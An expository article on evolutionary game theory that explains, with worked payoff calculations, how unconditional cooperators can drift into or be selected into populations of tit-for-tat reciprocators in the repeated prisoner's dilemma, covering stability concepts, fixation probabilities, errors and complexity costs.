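# Whether unconditional cooperators can invade populations of reciprocators in repeated social dilemmas

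## Repeated dilemmas, strategies and what it means to invade

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between individuals who meet repeatedly and make their help depend on the help they have received. In the standard account from evolutionary game theory, which studies how the success of a behaviour changes its frequency in a population, such cooperation lasts because players who withhold cooperation from defectors make defection unprofitable. This account is incomplete because nobody has occasion to retaliate when everyone cooperates. A player who would retaliate and one who never would then behave identically and earn the same. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, describe how a mutant that has lost the capacity to punish does no worse than the residents and may take over by chance, which leaves the population open to a second mutant that exploits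 players who cannot punish. How often this happens, and whether it reduces cooperation, depends on the game, the available strategies and how strategies spread.

### The dilemma and its repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses the customary names for the four payoffs. Each player receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would rather have R than P. Authors who study repeated games usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players can't do as well by taking turns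 exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

The donation game is the special case in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, with b greater than c. Its payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 5 and c = 1, these are 5, 4, 0 and −1, and a player gains 1 by defecting whether or not the other player cooperates. This equal gain simplifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't hold for all payoffs. With another common set (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

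Repetition helps sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most models avoid this problem by assuming that another round follows each one with a fixed continuation probability δ. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 for δ = 0.9.

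Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a player who always cooperates earns 4 a round if b = 5 and c = 1, or 40 over an average game at δ = 0.9. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always cooperating earns more if (b − c)/(1 − δ) exceeds b, which is the same as δ > c/b. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, give this threshold as the condition for cooperation to be stable at all. Here it is only 0.2, so anything above 1.25 expected rounds is enough. The prospect of further rounds makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because by the folk theorem a repeated game with a high enough δ has equilibria at every level of cooperation, including none.

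### Five strategies and their notation

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. Much of the literature considers only memory-one strategies, which depend on just the last round. A player then has four probabilities of cooperating, one each after CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's own move is listed first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. The table follows the notation in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak 2026) and adds the opening move, which the four probabilities leave out.

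| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate (ALLC) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect (ALLD) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TFT became famous by winning two computer tournaments for which Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. Entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. GTFT differs from TFT only in that it cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. WSLS repeats its move after receiving T or R and changes it after P or S, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

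TFT, GTFT and WSLS are reciprocators because their cooperation depends on what the other player has done, whereas ALLC and ALLD ignore the other player's actions. A strategy is tolerant if it answers defection with cooperation more often than the residents do. GTFT is therefore tolerant in a population of TFT players, and ALLC is the most tolerant strategy because it always cooperates.

The column for CC shows the difficulty. ALLC, TFT, GTFT and WSLS all have a 1 there, and all four open with cooperation. When any two of them meet and neither makes a mistake, every round is CC, so the other three columns are never used. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, and a partner if it is nice and can also sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. ALLC is nice but is not a partner, because the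 best reply to it is to defect.

When TFT plays ALLD, TFT cooperates in round one and earns −1, while ALLD defects and earns 5. From round two on, TFT copies ALLD's defection and both earn 0, so TFT loses 1 in total. When ALLC plays ALLD, ALLC earns −1 and ALLD earns 5 in every round. When TFT plays ALLC, both cooperate and earn 4 in every round, so an observer could not tell which player was which.

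The next table gives the average total of these payoffs over a whole game for δ = 0.9. Each entry is what the row strategy earns against the column strategy.

| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 40 | 40 | −10 |
| TFT | 40 | 40 | −1 |
| ALLD | 50 | 5 | 0 |

### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability

V(X, Y) denotes what strategy X earns against strategy Y. X is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy does better against X than X does against itself, that is, if V(X, X) ≥ V(Y, X) for every strategy Y.

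Evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, is a stricter condition. Every rival Y must either do strictly worse than X against X, or tie with X there and do worse than X against Y (V(X, X) = V(Y, X) and V(X, Y) > V(Y, Y)). The second requirement matters because selection doesn't act against a tying rival while it is rare, and as its numbers grow, its members start to meet one another. Neutral stability weakens the final inequality from > to ≥, so a rival may tie with X against both X and Y.

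ALLC is not even a Nash equilibrium, because ALLD earns 50 against it and ALLC earns only 40. TFT is a Nash equilibrium, because TFT and ALLC both earn 40 against it and ALLD earns 5. But TFT is not evolutionarily stable, because ALLC earns the same as TFT, 40, against both TFT and ALLC. Neutral stability allows such ties. ALLD satisfies all these conditions against TFT and ALLC, because it earns 0 against itself, while TFT would earn −1 and ALLC −10.

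A strategy can also be a Nash equilibrium without being neutrally stable. If δ is lowered to exactly 0.2, TFT and ALLD each earn a total of 5 against TFT, so nobody gains by switching and TFT remains a Nash equilibrium. But against ALLD, ALLD earns 0 and TFT earns −1, so any defectors who enter will become more common.

All these conclusions depend on which rival strategies are included. If we add a suspicious version of TFT that opens with defection, ALLD also loses its evolutionary stability, because both strategies always defect against themselves and each other, earning 0 every time. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) summarises the general result that when the game allows every strategy, none is evolutionarily stable, but infinitely many are neutrally stable.

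An invasion can be neutral, selective or indirect. In a neutral invasion, the newcomer earns exactly what the residents earn and spreads by luck. The textbook example is ALLC among TFT players. In a selective invasion, the newcomer spreads because it earns more, as ALLD does among ALLC players. An indirect invasion starts with a neutral newcomer and ends with a selective one. For example, ALLC can drift into a population of TFT players, and once it is common enough, ALLD can invade, although TFT alone would have kept ALLD out. Such sequences are one cause of the cycles of cooperation and defection that often appear in simulations.

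### How strategies spread

In these models, strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. This can happen through biological evolution, where successful individuals leave more offspring, who inherit their behaviour, or through cultural evolution, where people imitate those who do well. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that imitation demands more of individuals, who have to be aware of other strategies and identify the ones with higher payoffs, whereas inheritance requires no particular cognitive ability.

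"Evolution" also covers the replacement of software agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the units of selection because these are what developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 users of AI assistants who tend to copy the model and general instructions of users with higher payoffs. The same mathematics applies to such cases, though its assumptions may fit them less well. The standard evolutionary models assume that newcomers arrive one at a time and by chance, whereas a developer can change thousands of copies of an agent at once, and such changes are seldom random.

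For very large populations the usual model is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current mix of opponents, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. Strategies that earn more than π̄ become more common and those that earn less become rarer, with no random variation.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort contests between two strategies into dominance, bistability, coexistence and neutrality. The payoff table above contains all of these except coexistence. ALLD dominates ALLC because it earns more at every mixture, so it takes over from any starting share. TFT and ALLD are bistable. If x is the share of TFT, TFT earns 40x − (1 − x) and ALLD earns 5x, and these payoffs are equal at x = 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent. TFT takes over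 above that share and disappears below it. TFT and ALLC are neutral. Their payoffs are equal at every mixture, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the mixture doesn't change.

Real populations are finite, and their composition fluctuates. The Moran process models this with a population of fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the individual's average payoff and w, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness. At w = 0, every individual is equally likely to reproduce. With a small probability μ, the offspring mutates and adopts a random strategy instead of its parent's.

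If no further mutants appear, one strategy sooner or later takes over completely. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy is the one to do so, and its derivation is short. Let rᵢ be the residents' fitness divided by the newcomers' fitness when there are i newcomers. The number of newcomers is then rᵢ times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. From this it follows that going from i to i + 1 newcomers raises the chance of a takeover by rᵢ times as much as going from i − 1 to i did. The increments have to add up to 1, since the chance is 0 with no newcomers and 1 when nobody else is left, and the very first increment is ρ itself. Therefore

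ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …)

where the last term is the product of all N − 1 ratios. If newcomers and residents always have the same fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, take this as their benchmark: selection favours a replacement if ρ is greater than 1/N and opposes it if ρ is smaller.

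In a population of ten, a single ALLC player among nine TFT players takes over with a probability of exactly 0.1, however intense selection is. With the payoffs in the table and w = 0.01, a single TFT player among nine ALLD players starts with a lower fitness than they have (0.980 against 0.996), but its fixation probability is still about 0.135. If chance produces a second TFT player, the two earn 40 from each other, and selection favors TFT from then on.

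Selection can therefore oppose a lone newcomer but still favour its strategy replacing the residents' strategy, which is why Nowak and colleagues set two conditions for evolutionary stability in a finite population. A lone newcomer must have lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. In this example, ALLD meets the first condition but fails the second, although it is evolutionarily stable against TFT in an infinite population.

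Many models of imitation replace birth and death with a comparison between two individuals. A learner adopts a role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the learner's and β is the intensity of selection. When the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half in both directions, so a neutral newcomer again has a fixation probability of 1/N. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, ran an imitation process of this general type with 20 players, rare mutation and only the strategies ALLC, TFT and ALLD. The population spent a significant amount of time in mixtures of TFT and ALLC, where everyone cooperates and only chance alters the proportions.

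## Why tolerant strategies can enter a reciprocating population by chance

If nobody makes a mistake, selection favors neither ALLC nor TFT over the other, because both earn b − c, or 4 a round, against themselves and each other. The same is true of any two strategies that never defect first. Both cooperate in round one, and because neither ever sees a defection, both keep cooperating however long the game lasts. This is true regardless of how many past rounds the strategies take into account, and even if they respond to defection at random, as GTFT does.

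Many strategies tie with TFT, and most of them are more tolerant. A deterministic memory-one strategy is nice if it opens with cooperation and cooperates after CC. It can respond to each of CD, DC and DD with either C or D, so there are eight such strategies, and TFT ties with the other seven. Six of those seven cooperate after CD, DD or both. The seventh, Grudge, never cooperates again after any defection. TFT always answers defection with defection, so no strategy can be less tolerant in this respect. If chance replaces TFT with another strategy from this group, the population can therefore become more tolerant but not less, although selection favours none of these replacements.

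Imitation easily introduces tolerant strategies into a reciprocating population. Someone copying a successful TFT player sees only that player's moves, and in a fully cooperative population those are all C. GTFT, ALLC and countless other rules would produce the same moves, so an imitator can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and still adopt a different strategy.

### How far and how fast neutral strategies drift

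In a Moran process where i of the N players use ALLC and the rest use TFT, the number of ALLC players rises by one when an ALLC player reproduces and a TFT player dies. This has probability (i/N)(1 − i/N), and a fall by one is equally likely. With a single ALLC player in a population of 100, each probability is 0.99 per cent, so nothing changes in about 98 steps out of 100. Each probability peaks at one quarter when the population is evenly split, and even then half the steps change nothing. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) therefore describes the neutral process as "lazy".

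The number of ALLC players is as likely to rise as to fall, so its expected value stays constant. Under this neutral drift, a single ALLC player has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, i players have an i/N chance, and a lone mutant's descendants have a 1/j chance of ever numbering j. In a population of 100, one mutant in 100 takes over, but one in 20 has 20 descendants at some point. This matters because defectors may be able to enter long before TFT has disappeared.

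The descendants of one mutant spend an average of N/j steps at j players before they disappear or take over. For mutants that succeed, this average is multiplied by j, because j players are j times as likely to take over as one. Their descendants therefore spend an average of N steps at every number from 1 to N − 1. Since N births make one generation, a successful mutant's descendants take over in N − 1 generations on average.

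| Single neutral mutant | General result | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking over | 1/N | 1 per cent |
| Average time until takeover or disappearance | N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps | 518 steps, or 5.2 generations |
| Average time if it takes over | N(N − 1) steps | 9,900 steps, or 99 generations |
| Average time if it disappears | Follows from the rows above | 423 steps, or 4.2 generations |

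Most tolerant mutants vanish within a few generations, and the few that take over the population need far longer. Successful mutants arise equally often in populations of any size. If a small share u of births turns TFT into ALLC, a population of N produces Nu new mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so u successful mutants arise per generation on average. With u = 0.0001, about one arises every 10,000 generations, whether the population is 100 or 1,000. In the larger population, it then needs about 999 generations to take over.

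These times assume that any player's offspring can replace any other player. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) compares this well-mixed case with a ring on which offspring replace only immediate neighbours. The chance of a takeover is still i/N, but change can happen only where a block of ALLC players borders TFT players. The average number of steps for a successful takeover therefore grows with the cube of N instead of the square. For 100 players, a successful takeover takes about 1,670 generations on average, compared with 99 in the well-mixed population.

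### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that TFT, once common, resists invasion if the players are likely enough to meet again. Their test amounted to the Nash condition, which TFT meets, but that condition disregards ties in payoff. The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein pointed this out in a short 1984 commentary. Their example was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. If it enters a TFT population, everyone continues to cooperate and selection does not remove it. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give ALLC as the simplest illustration of the same failure.

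A rival that only ties with reciprocators can gain an advantage once a third strategy is present, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. A pure strategy never chooses its moves at random. Their argument uses suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies the other player's last move.

| Round | TFT's move | Suspicious player's move | TFT earns | Tit-for-two-tats' move | Suspicious player's move | Tit-for-two-tats earns |
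|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | −1 | C | D | −1 |
| 2 | D | C | 5 | C | C | 4 |
| 3 | C | D | −1 | C | C | 4 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | C | C | 4 |

In round two, TFT retaliates against the suspicious player's opening defection, while the suspicious player copies TFT's opening cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and TFT averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2 a round. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the first defection, and the suspicious player copies its cooperation. Both then cooperate from round two onwards, so the average payoff of tit-for-two-tats approaches 4 as the game goes on.

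With δ = 0.9, tit-for-two-tats earns a total of 35 against a suspicious player, while TFT earns about 18.4. Each earns 40 against itself and against the other. If 1 per cent of the population is suspicious, tit-for-two-tats averages 39.95 and TFT 39.78. The difference is small, but selection now favours tit-for-two-tats, so its spread no longer depends on luck.

ALLC gains in the same way, because it also does not retaliate against the opening defection and earns 35. Whether this is enough depends on which other rare strategies are present. Against ALLD, TFT loses 1, tit-for-two-tats 1.9 and ALLC 10. Tit-for-two-tats therefore does better than TFT unless ALLD players outnumber suspicious ones by more than about 18 to 1, while ALLC loses its advantage at a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. An occasional suspicious player can thus help unconditional cooperators invade, but a similar number of additional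 defectors can cancel the effect.

The example generalises to every pure strategy X. Two X players always go through the same sequence of moves, so they never use X's responses to any other sequence. Suppose a strategy Z departs from this sequence at some point, and Y is a copy of X except that it makes the opposite move in the next round. If Z then cooperates with players who made Y's move and defects against those who made X's, Y can earn more than X against Z. At worst, Y loses 1 in the round where it differs and gains 4 in each later round, so it earns more if 4δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 0.2.

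Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the condition for the general prisoner's dilemma as δ exceeding the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). In the donation game both fractions equal c/b, which is also the threshold above which TFT can keep out ALLD. The conditions that make reciprocity work therefore also prevent it from being evolutionarily stable. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that choose moves at random.

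### In what sense TFT is still stable

These results seemed to contradict Axelrod and Hamilton. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) concluded that part of Axelrod's account was false but that its main intuition was correct in a specific sense. They distinguish strong stability, in which the residents eliminate every small invasion, from weak stability, in which they only survive it. No pure strategy is strongly stable in the repeated game, because each has a neutral rival that selection can't remove, but TFT can be weakly stable.

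The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives the payoff conditions behind the dispute. In the table, V(X, Y) is what X earns against Y, and the last column is for δ = 0.9.

| Condition | Requirement for X against every rival Y | Does TFT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | V(X, X) ≥ V(Y, X) | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | V(X, X) > V(Y, X), or a tie and V(X, Y) > V(Y, Y) | No: ALLC ties on both counts |
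| Boyd and Lorberbaum | V(X, X) > V(Y, X), or a tie and V(X, Z) ≥ V(Y, Z) for every third strategy Z | No: tit-for-two-tats does better against suspicious players |
| Bendor and Swistak | V(X, X) > V(Y, X), or a tie and V(X, Y) ≥ V(Y, Y) | Yes |

Bendor and Swistak's condition is neutral stability. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because papers use the same term for different tests. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), for instance, calls TFT evolutionarily stable because selection opposes an invading defector, then describes how ALLC can drift in. Both statements are correct if the first concerns only ALLD.

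TFT can be weakly stable even though tit-for-two-tats earns more in the presence of suspicious players, because selection removes those players. They earn about 21.6 against TFT, while the residents earn 40 from each other. Suppose that a few tit-for-two-tats players and 1 per cent suspicious players enter once. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of tit-for-two-tats to TFT rises by only about 0.9 per cent before the suspicious players are gone, and after that the remaining strategies earn equal payoffs again. For tit-for-two-tats to displace TFT, suspicious players must keep entering, for example through recurrent mutation.

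If tit-for-two-tats becomes the resident strategy, a suspicious player earns 41 against it, 1 more than the residents earn from each other, because tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a single defection. Suspicious players then spread without help from mutation. But they earn 0 from one another, so their share levels off at 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent, which is enough to keep TFT at a disadvantage.

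Strategies with any level of cooperation, from none to complete, can be weakly stable. But according to Bendor and Swistak, retaliatory cooperators need the smallest share of the population to be stable, and strategies of pure defection need the largest. In the contest between TFT and ALLD at δ = 0.9, for example, TFT's threshold is 1/36 of the population, so ALLD needs more than 35/36. The theorem covers all possible invaders, so the thresholds it implies can't be lower than those in this one contest.

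Weak stability gives TFT limited protection against drift because it concerns one sufficiently small invasion of a very large population. In a finite population, newcomers keep arriving, and selection doesn't restore TFT's share after a neutral strategy has reduced it. TFT can therefore survive each invasion and still lose its majority over a long series of them.

### How mistakes make some strategies stable

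All these ties depend on responses that the players never use. Implementation errors trigger those responses and also make the payoffs of TFT and ALLC unequal. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that with such errors a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets this requirement because cooperating with a player who always intends to defect lowers one's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. Suspicious tit-for-tat ties with ALLD when nobody errs, but with errors it earns less than ALLD because it responds to accidental cooperation by cooperating intentionally.

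TFT doesn't meet the requirement. Suppose one of two TFT players has just defected by mistake. If the other follows TFT and retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns about 21.6 over the rest of the game at δ = 0.9, assuming no further mistakes. If that player overlooked the defection instead, cooperation would resume and the player would earn 40.

Boyd found that a modified TFT, now usually called contrite tit-for-tat, does qualify. A player who has defected by mistake cooperates in the next round and does not strike back when the partner retaliates once. The retaliator earns 5 in that round, and both then return to cooperation. An ALLC player in the retaliator's position would cooperate and earn only 4. ALLC therefore earns 1 less each time a partner makes a mistake, so it can no longer enter on equal terms.

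In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, Lorberbaum and colleagues (2002) reached a related result by excluding perfectly reliable players. In their model, every strategy cooperates with a probability of at least e and at most 1 − e after any history, whereas the earlier impossibility proofs had allowed probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. With this restriction and a sufficiently small e, they found exactly three evolutionarily stable strategies with a memory of one move, which were error-prone versions of WSLS, Grudge and ALLD. TFT is not among them, and neither is contrite tit-for-tat, whose players need to know who was at fault as well as what happened in the last round.

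The payoffs also matter. *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens, 2013), an unpublished student draft, gives 2R > T + P as the condition for WSLS and R + 2S < 3P for Grudge. With b = 5 and c = 1, WSLS meets its condition, since 8 is greater than 5, but Grudge does not, since 2 is not less than 0. The payoffs in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* (Pal, Lambert and Nowak, 2025) for very long games with rare errors confirm that Grudge fails. Grudge players earn 0 a round from each other because a mistake ends their cooperation, whereas ALLC earns 2/3 against Grudge. Only two of the three listed strategies therefore remain in this game. In comments attached to Clemens's draft, a reviewer doubts the 2002 proof itself but doesn't identify an error in it.

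These short lists do not include every stable strategy. Leimar and McNamara note that many relatively simple strategies are stable once players make mistakes. But this stability may give little protection against invasion if mistakes are rare and games are short. With δ = 0.9, a game averages ten rounds, or 20 moves. If one move in 10,000 is a mistake, only about one game in 500 contains one. A rival that differs from the residents only after mistakes then earns almost exactly what they do, and in a small population, whether it spreads still depends mostly on chance.

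## How mistakes and the cost of vigilance favour always-cooperate

ALLC and TFT tie only if players never make mistakes and if watching a partner and remembering what they did does not lower a player's payoff. Hirshleifer and Martinez Coll concluded in *What Strategies Can Support the Evolutionary Emergence of Cooperation?* (1988) that TFT is no longer robustly successful if either condition fails. When either fails and there are no defectors, ALLC earns a higher payoff than the resident TFT players, so it spreads by selection as well as by chance.

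### One mistake between two TFT players

Suppose two TFT players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | C | D | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | D (mistake) | D | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | D | D | 0 | 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They keep swapping roles until one of them makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, as A does in round 5, both keep defecting until one cooperates by accident, which restarts the alternation.

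Let ε be the small probability that a move goes wrong. A mistake by either player turns mutual cooperation (CC) or mutual defection (DD) into alternation, so each of these states ends with a probability of about 2ε per round. Alternation turns into CC with probability ε and into DD with probability ε. Over a very long game, the pair must enter CC as often as it leaves it, so 2ε times the share of rounds spent in CC equals ε times the share spent alternating. CC therefore takes up half as many rounds as alternation, and so does DD. The pair spends a quarter of the rounds in CC, a quarter in DD and half alternating, split equally between CD and DC.

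In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) give TFT's average payoff against itself as (R + S + T + P)/4. In the donation game this is (b − c)/2, or 2 a round instead of the 4 from full cooperation. Rarer mistakes delay the decline to this long-run average but don't change it. Strategies that sometimes overlook a defection avoid most of this loss, but TFT always retaliates.

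ALLC prevents the alternation. If a TFT player defects against ALLC by mistake, ALLC still cooperates in the next round and the TFT player copies that cooperation, so ALLC loses 5 once. If ALLC defects by mistake, it gains 1 and then loses 5 when the TFT player retaliates. Each kind of mistake happens with probability ε per round, so ALLC earns about 4 − 9ε against TFT, or 3.91 if one move in 100 goes wrong. The general formulas that Imhof and colleagues derive for rare errors give the same figure.

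### How ALLC's advantage fades

Let y be the share of TFT players in a population that otherwise consists of ALLC. If mistakes are rare and games very long, ALLC earns about b − c against everyone. TFT earns about b − c against ALLC but only (b − c)/2 against TFT, so its average is (1 − y)(b − c) + y(b − c)/2. Subtracting this from b − c gives ALLC's advantage:

(b − c)y/2

With b = 5 and c = 1, ALLC's advantage per round is 2y, where y is TFT's share of the population. A lone ALLC player among TFT players therefore earns almost 2 more per round than they do, but the advantage falls to 1 when half the population is ALLC and to 0.2 when TFT is down to 10 per cent. It shrinks because it comes from TFT players retaliating against each other after mistakes, which happens less often as ALLC spreads. Under the replicator equation, TFT's share takes about 5 units of time to fall from 50 to 10 per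 cent and about 46 to fall from 10 to 1 per cent.

TFT doesn't quite disappear. When an ALLC player defects by mistake, a TFT partner retaliates once, which raises its own payoff by 1, and ALLC does not retaliate in turn. Against ALLC, TFT therefore earns ε more per round than ALLC does, where ε is the chance of a mistake on each move. This gain exceeds TFT's losses from retaliation between TFT players when TFT's share is below about ε/2, so in an infinite population the two strategies coexist with TFT at that share. With one mistake in 100 moves, TFT's share would be about 0.5 per cent, which is less than one player in a population of 100.

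In a finite population, the advantage makes a takeover more likely but not certain. If ALLC earns 4 per round against everyone, and TFT earns 4 against ALLC and 2 against TFT, a single ALLC player in a population of ten has a fixation probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.1 without selection. This assumes an intensity of selection of w = 0.1 and fitness based on the average payoff per round.

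### Short games and unequal mistakes

The payoff of (b − c)/2 is a long-run average, and many games end before the players get close to it. After the first move, each TFT player copies its partner's previous move, but does the opposite by mistake with probability ε. A move in round n is therefore cooperative with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2, and the expected payoff in that round is this probability times b − c. The expected payoff starts near 4 and falls towards 2. It reaches 3 after about 34 rounds if players make one mistake in 100 moves, and after almost 3,500 rounds if they make one in 10,000.

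The next table gives average payoffs per round in a population of TFT players, including the rounds before anything has gone wrong.

| Expected rounds | TFT, 1 mistake in 100 moves | ALLC, 1 in 100 | TFT, 1 in 10,000 | ALLC, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.66 | 3.92 | 3.996 | 3.999 |
| 100 | 2.66 | 3.91 | 3.961 | 3.999 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 3.91 | 3.667 | 3.999 |

In ten-round games with one mistake in 10,000 moves, ALLC's advantage is only about 0.003 a round, so in a small population it spreads or dies out mostly by chance. Selection matters far more if the games last 1,000 rounds or if mistakes are a hundred times as common.

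The calculation also assumes that players are as likely to cooperate by accident as to defect by accident. Pal and colleagues allow errors in both directions and find that two TFT players visit the four outcomes equally often, but this depends on the two rates being equal. Suppose that an intended cooperation fails with probability e₁ and an intended defection with probability e₂. In the long run, the moves that go from cooperation to defection must balance those that go the other way, so the share of cooperative moves is e₂/(e₁ + e₂). Two TFT players then each earn

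(b − c) × e₂/(e₁ + e₂)

per round. If accidental defection is three times as common as accidental cooperation, they earn 1. If it is nine times less common, they earn 3.6. If players can only defect by accident, every pair of TFT players ends up in permanent mutual defection and earns 0 from then on, because nothing can restart cooperation.

If both kinds of mistake are rare, ALLC still earns about 4 against TFT, because it defects only by mistake and so does not prolong retaliation. Its advantage is therefore (b − c)y × e₁/(e₁ + e₂), which is 3y in the first of these examples and 0.4y in the second. In practice, it is probably easier to fail to help, through illness, forgetfulness or a lack of means, than to help by accident. If so, the symmetrical model overstates how well TFT does.

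### The cost of an unused capacity

Even without mistakes, TFT is at a disadvantage if players have to maintain the ability to retaliate. Economists usually model this by treating strategies as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. ALLC needs only one state, while TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

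Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumed that players want the highest average payoff and, between strategies that earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states, even if they would never use the extra states. TFT is then not even a Nash equilibrium, because two TFT players never use their defecting states, and either could switch to ALLC and earn the same payoff with one fewer state. Rubinstein compares this to how institutions and human abilities decay or are discarded when people do not use them regularly.

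van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, subtract an explicit cost k for each state from the average payoff per round. In a population of only ALLC and TFT, everyone earns 4 from the game. ALLC is left with 4 − k and TFT with 4 − 2k, so ALLC earns k more for any k above zero. With k = 0.01, the payoffs are 3.99 and 3.98. This advantage is the same at every mixture of the two strategies. Mistakes give ALLC a large advantage that shrinks as it spreads, whereas complexity costs usually give it a small one that lasts until TFT is gone.

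Mistakes and the cost of vigilance can also work against each other, because when mistakes are rare, the gain from punishing them may be too small to offset the cost of the vigilance that would make a strategy stable. This gain, which lets contrite tit-for-tat keep ALLC out, is only about ε per round. If the strategy's extra machinery costs more than that, ALLC can invade it too. The small share of TFT that can survive among ALLC players depends on the same gain and disappears if k is greater than about ε.

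### Which automata survive

If idle states put a reciprocator at a disadvantage, it could avoid this by using its defecting state in normal play. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, identified Tat-for-Tit as such a strategy. It is a version of WSLS that opens with defection.

Two Tat-for-Tit players both defect in round one and cooperate from round two on, so each uses both of its states. They lose one round of cooperation, which with δ = 0.9 gives each a total of 36 instead of 40. ALLC needs only one state, but it cannot replace them because Tat-for-Tit defects in every round against a partner who always cooperates. ALLC would lose 10 in total. Binmore's review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* explains the opening defection as a way of finding out whether the other player can be exploited.

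Binmore and Samuelson used a modified test of evolutionary stability in which complexity matters only when two strategies earn the same payoff against both the residents and the newcomer. TFT fails this test because ALLC ties with it in both cases and has fewer states. A population of Tat-for-Tit passes. They also proved that only utilitarian outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, are viable in their sense, so players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate after an initial phase.

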